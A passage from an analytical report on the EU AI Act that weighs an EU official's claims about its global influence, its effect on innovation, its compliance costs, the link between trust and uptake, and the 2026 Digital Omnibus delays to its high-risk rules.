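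Brazil's bill looks most like the Act but was not yet law as of the latest reports. The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that it sorts systems by the risk they pose to people's lives and fundamental rights, with different rules for each level. It has since stalled in the lower house. In June, Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026) reported that the chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had postponed the vote until he had an agreement with the Senate. By July the vote had slipped until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). In August, speakers at a debate were still discussing how the law should protect journalism and copyright, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais,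 aponta debate* (2026).

The EU could plausibly have influenced Brazil's AI bill, since Brazil's data protection law drew on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). But Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, said that Brazil "does not copy the EU". In Privacy Laws & Business' *AI and privacy*, he notes that the Brazilian bill required human rights impact assessments for all systems, while the EU requires them only in certain sectors. His comparison may not fit every version of the bill, which Andrews (2025) described as recently toned down. According to the EU's own account of the São Paulo meeting, Brazil and Chile presented their efforts as an exercise of "national technological sovereignty".

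Some would-be followers have dropped out. Canada had an AI bill before its parliament when Heikkilä spoke in 2024, and later abandoned it.

### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU without a treaty. The effect is de jure when other governments pass similar laws, and de facto when companies apply EU rules worldwide because running separate versions of a product costs more. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* lists conditions for the effect, including strict rules, customers or companies that cannot easily avoid them, and a product that is hard to split by market.

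*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) explains how the Act could produce both forms. The argument is strongest for general-purpose models. Training one costs so much that a company is unlikely to build a second model for Europe, and once it has tested and documented the model for the AI Office, users elsewhere may benefit from the same work. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that many companies made a similar calculation about the GDPR. The argument is less convincing for finished products, which companies can withhold from the EU. Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026) reports that Apple had not launched its Siri AI there, although that dispute concerned the Digital Markets Act rather than the AI Act.

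Crum argues against expecting a Brussels effect. Privacy law dealt with fairly well-understood harms, while regulators are still unsure what the main risks of AI are and which rules reduce them. The Act therefore relies heavily on procedures and leaves much open, so other countries have no finished standard to copy. Crum expects governments, including the EU, to watch each other and borrow selectively. He wrote in August 2025, before most of the Act applied, but the Korean and Japanese laws fit his prediction better than they fit the Brussels effect.

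### The EU's case in late 2026

The EU is now promoting its approach to AI regulation despite open American opposition. On 1 September 2026, at a G20 ministerial meeting in North Carolina, the US official Michael Kratsios launched the Carolina Principles, which urge G20 governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, replied that the two sides were not so far apart in practice (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). She said that Europe regulates in advance, while the US often reaches a similar result through court cases, and that American states already have hundreds of rules.

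Stan compares this with a settlement in August between Meta and 51 attorneys general, in which the company agreed to limit teenagers' time on Instagram and Facebook. The settlement shows that American litigation can impose detailed restrictions on a technology company, but it is only indirect evidence about AI because it concerned social media. Virkkunen's reply also does little to support the Act as a model, because if the US can reach similar protections through its courts and states, other countries can too.

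The EU's own delays have also weakened its example. Korea's rules for high-impact systems took effect in January 2026, while the EU has postponed its equivalent duties until December 2027. Governments that want to know how such rules work in practice can now look to Korea first. But in The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party*, half a year after the Korean law took effect, the legislator called for reviewing it every year.

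## His answers to the charge that the Act stifles innovation

In early July 2025, between Heikkilä's panels in Norway and Geneva, more than 45 European companies signed a letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They included Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral. The EU AI Champions Initiative, which published the letter, now lists 58 signatories, some of them trade associations. General Catalyst, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, leads the initiative.

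The signatories accept regulation in principle but object to "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" EU rules, which they say threaten European AI developers and make it harder for ordinary companies to use AI at scale. When they wrote, the duties for general-purpose models were a month away and the code of practice had not been published. A company that can't tell whether its product is high-risk, or what compliance will involve, may drop the product, and studies of compliance costs won't include that loss. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, had already complained that the Commission's estimate left out small firms that the rules would deter from investing in AI. Mario Draghi's report on EU competitiveness called the Act's ambitions "commendable" but warned that uncertainty could shut European companies out of early AI innovations.

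The letter contains no figures or examples of abandoned products, but some governments shared the concern. According to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*, Poland had suggested a pause in June and the Czech Republic wanted one of at least two years. The Commission refused. On 4 July, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, "There is no grace period. There is no pause" (The Decoder, *No grace period, no pause*, 2025).

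Heikkilä had made most of his replies to the charge before the letter appeared.

### How many systems the Act leaves alone

In Norway, he called the Act innovation-friendly because it would not affect "80% according to our estimate, maybe 85%" of the AI systems "that we see around".

This is a forecast from 2021. According to a European Commission FAQ page, the Commission estimated when preparing its proposal that 85 per cent of systems would face no requirements at all. In its impact assessment that year, the Commission said it could not give a precise estimate because the legislators had not yet decided which uses would be high-risk. It reasoned that such uses would be exceptional, so "no more than 5% to 15%" of applications should face the requirements. The upper limit of 15 per cent would leave 85 per cent without them. The origin of Heikkilä's lower figure, 80 per cent, is unclear.

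The subtraction removes only high-risk systems. Chatbots and image generators, which carry transparency duties, end up among the "unaffected".

Heikkilä's figures imply that the Act affects 30 to 40 out of 200 systems. appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) classified more than 100 real systems under the drafts then being discussed. It found 18 per cent high-risk and 42 per cent low-risk, and could not place the remaining 40 per cent. At those rates, 200 systems would include 36 high-risk and 80 unclear ones, so the high-risk total could be anywhere from 36 to 116, depending on how authorities read the criteria. The sample came mostly from industry, according to appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, and the analysis did not take account of the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk.

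The *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023) applied the Commission's original draft to AI products and projects from Germany. It found that the Act would regulate about 30 per cent of them (60 out of 200), but noted that its database was not representative.

The largest classification since the Act became law looks less favourable to Heikkilä's case at first. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 paper from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, covers 628 German AI start-ups. A language model sorted their products, and lawyers reviewed the results. The paper found 142 start-ups with a high-risk use (about 23%), 147 with only transparency duties (23%) and 270 with neither (43%), and could not classify 69 (11%).

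But the study classifies each start-up by its riskiest use, and the 628 companies had 2,451 uses in total. If each of the 142 had only one high-risk use, those would make up about 6 per cent of all uses, which is within the Commission's range. The true share of uses is probably between that and the 25 per cent the institute reports for start-ups.

Transparency duties are a bigger problem for Heikkilä's figure of 80 to 85 per cent. Of the 111 start-ups in the study that build generative AI, 66 had transparency duties and another 14 were high-risk, so the Act affects 72 per cent of them. The Commission made its estimate before ChatGPT, when such products were much rarer. The figure is still believable as the share of systems that are not high-risk, but it is probably too high as the share with no duties under the Act. Telling users that they are talking to a machine is, however, a much lighter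 duty than a conformity assessment.

### What compliance costs

The share of systems the Act regulates also doesn't show how its costs are distributed. A company whose only product ranks job applicants doesn't benefit from the Act leaving spam filters unregulated. The institute found high-risk start-ups concentrated in health, transport and human resources.

The impact assessment estimated that a provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 per high-risk system, about 4 per cent of the assumed development cost of €170,000. It added up the maximum costs of data quality (€2,763), documentation (€4,390) and information for users (€3,627), then cut the total by roughly a third because companies would do some of this work anyway. Its estimate for the whole EU was €100 million to €500 million by 2025. The per-system estimate excludes the cost of any outside assessment the Act requires and the €5,000 to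 €8,000 a year that a business using the system might spend on human oversight.

The appliedAI Institute quotes a much higher figure of €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for a company with 50 employees and one product. Both figures trace back to the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which outside consultants wrote.

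Most of the gap probably comes from the quality management system, the documented internal procedures that providers of high-risk systems need. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Ben Mueller, who wrote a critical cost study for the Center for Data Innovation, included it and said that setting one up costs hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had one, so counting it would be "misleading". That seems right for a maker of medical devices, but much less so for a new company selling recruitment software.

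Each source has an interest in the figure it gives. The Commission was defending its own proposal. Mueller's centre belongs to ITIF, a think tank partly funded by technology companies. The appliedAI Institute produced its report in a programme, funded by the Bavarian government, that helps companies comply, and the report recommends more such support. The figures are also all forecasts, because the high-risk duties do not yet apply and nobody has measured what they cost.

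The Act does not seem to have deterred investors so far. High-risk start-ups in the institute's sample had raised €7.2 million on average, against €5.7 million for low-risk ones. This is weak evidence that the Act does no harm, because a few large deals pull these averages up, and medical devices and self-driving vehicles need a lot of capital under any law.

### One law instead of 27

Heikkilä claims that without the Act, member states would have regulated AI themselves, leaving companies with a patchwork of rules. This is a counterfactual, and nobody can know how many national laws there would have been. The impact assessment cites a 2020 analysis that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030, compared with separate national action. That analysis concerned a hypothetical framework, so it provides little evidence about the Act.

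The argument is strongest for small companies, which may not sell enough in each country to recover the cost of hiring lawyers there. Hacker, Kilian and Costas interviewed companies for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) and found broadly positive views of the Act, partly because it sets common standards across member states. Kilian appears to be the Robert Kilian who signed the July letter for the German AI Association, so even a critic of the Act's timetable reports support for a single law. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, the foundation that published the full study, stresses in the preface that simplification does not mean deregulation.

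The appliedAI Institute warns, however, that national authorities could classify the same system differently even under a single Act. The Commission itself gave "governance fragmentation" as a reason to move some supervision to the AI Office in 2026. Heikkilä's point about preventing 27 national AI laws also does not address overlaps between EU laws, which the companies complained about. Draghi's report singled out overlaps between the Act and the GDPR.

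### Public money

In Norway Heikkilä called it "a common misconception that we only do regulation" and said the EU had been increasing its investment in innovation. He gave no figures, but the Commission says it has committed nearly €700 million to GenAI4EU, a programme for generative AI in strategic industries. By April 2026 it had also earmarked €1 billion in funding calls to encourage the use of AI, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*.

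The impact assessment projected that total AI investment in the EU would reach €30 billion to €65 billion by 2025. A sum of €1 billion is 1.5 to 3.3 per cent of that, and a funding programme may spread its money over several years. The same sum is at least twice the Commission's estimate of what high-risk compliance would cost the whole EU, but the companies that receive grants may not be the ones that pay for compliance.

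Capital may matter more than regulation for many start-ups. Clark Parsons, who heads the European Startup Network, said AI companies were moving to San Francisco for easier access to capital and early customers, among other things, rather than because of regulation itself, in Science|Business' *EU is ‘losing the narrative battle’ over AI Act, says UN adviser* (2024). His account supports Heikkilä's point that funding matters, but he argued that Europe should have fixed its innovation financing before it regulated AI.

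Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described those priorities rather differently from Heikkilä. She told Axios in June 2026 that "the main tool from our side is legislation", and also mentioned funding.

### From trust to benefits

Heikkilä's most ambitious argument is that the Act helps innovation. In May 2024 he said that trust is "the sine qua non for uptake" and that uptake is necessary for benefits, and he repeated the argument in July 2025. Lucilla Sioli, who heads the AI Office, makes the same case in CSIS's *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli*, where she calls innovation policy and trust policy "two sides of the same coin". The argument holds only if the Act makes people trust AI more, trust makes them use it, and use brings benefits.

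The claim that the Act raises trust is in tension with the claim that it leaves 80 to 85 per cent of systems alone, because it would have to raise trust mainly through the systems it regulates. This could happen, since people may worry most about hiring, policing and medicine, and confidence there could spread to other uses. But most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own systems, and the public may not find a self-declared CE marking very reassuring. The companies that Hacker and colleagues interviewed said the Act strengthens public trust, but this is evidence of the companies' beliefs about the public rather than of public trust itself.

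Sasha Rubel of Amazon Web Services, who moderated the July 2025 panel, said that organisations around the world name trust as an obstacle to adopting AI. This supports Heikkilä, although her company sells AI services. But "sine qua non" is too strong, because the person who has to trust a system is often not the one who chooses it. An employer decides whether to buy software that ranks applicants, and the applicants' distrust may not affect the sale. The employer may care more about whether the tool works and whether using it is legal. The Act could help with the legal question, but in 2025 the companies complained that it was making that question harder.

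The adoption figures can't show whether the Act has helped or harmed the uptake of AI. Sioli wants three quarters of EU companies to use AI. The share was 8 per cent in 2023, and Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, later put it at 13.5 per cent. Almost none of the Act's safeguards applied during that period, so Heikkilä can't credit them with the rise. Critics can't cite the low share as proof of harm either, because it was low before the Act. A survey showing that people who trust AI also use it more would be weak evidence that trust increases use, because using AI can also create trust in it, and income or digital skills can raise both.

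Uptake figures also don't measure benefits, because they count a company that tries AI in one department the same as one that rebuilds its production around it. A better test would compare the sales, prices and error rates of similar products just inside and just outside the high-risk list, before and after the duties begin.

Gabriele Mazzini, who drafted the Act, is more cautious than Heikkilä. In *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, an interview on the website of the investor Brighteye, he calls the idea that trustworthy AI is more likely to be adopted "a compelling theory" that "might prove true", and asks whether the Act's obligations are proportionate.

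In 2024, besides the count of CE-marked systems, Heikkilä suggested counting those registered in the EU database, but said that trust, the most important indicator, was hard to measure. When he called for follow-up in July 2025, he added that laws have a built-in mechanism for it, while softer approaches would have to add one. Neither the CE-mark count nor the registration count will be very informative until the high-risk duties apply. Even then, registrations could rise because high-risk AI is more widely used or because compliance with the duty to register has improved, and neither would show that people trust the systems.

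### The dates that moved

In May 2024 Heikkilä said the rules would apply in stages "to give providers time to adapt". The EU has since changed two of the four dates.

| Rules | Months after entry into force, as he announced | Original date | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 6 | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 12 | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
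| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 24 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 36 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, less than five months after Regnier had ruled out a pause. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the duties for listed high-risk uses were due to start. It delayed those duties by 16 months, giving providers 40 months to prepare instead of 24. The July signatories had wanted a two-year delay for these duties, and they got no delay for general-purpose models. The National Law Review warned companies not to treat the amendment as a broad pause.

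The Omnibus also changed the substance of the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias and expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), it removed machinery from the Act's direct application, and the Commission will instead set AI requirements under machinery law. It also lets the Commission limit the Act's application where other product laws contain similar AI requirements. Besides the new bans on sexual imagery, it gave providers until 2 December 2026 to put in place technical solutions for marking AI-generated content. It also delayed one of the Act's own measures to help innovators by giving national authorities until August 2027 to open regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under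 supervision.

Some see the Omnibus as an admission that the burden was too great. Axios reported that the EU had delayed key provisions after industry complained that they could hinder innovation. The German AI Association (KIBV, 2026) wrote that several of the proposed changes directly addressed positions it had advocated, including a later start for high-risk duties and a lighter duty to train staff.

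The official explanation is that the EU had fallen behind in its own preparations. A draft recital from the Council of the EU (2026) cites the late preparation of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. The delay to the Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems supports this explanation. The Commission had planned to publish them in February 2026 but released only a draft, on 19 May.

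Late standards explain the new dates well, because a company can't design a product to meet standards that don't exist. They don't explain the exemption for machinery, or the Commission's proposal to extend simplified documentation to another 8,250 mid-sized companies. Those changes reduce the burden whether or not the standards are ready, so they look more like concessions. But the central duties for high-risk systems survived, so the EU probably did not conclude that the Act's basic approach was too strict.

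Either explanation weakens Heikkilä's claim about time to adapt. Without standards and guidelines, providers could make only limited use of the original 24 months. Those preparing for the August 2026 deadline had no provisional agreement on a delay until 7 May, less than three months before it.

The delay also has a drawback by Heikkilä's own reasoning. According to a Council of the EU working document on the proposal, no AI system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. If, as Heikkilä argues, safeguards create the trust that leads people to use AI, postponing them by 16 months also delays that trust.
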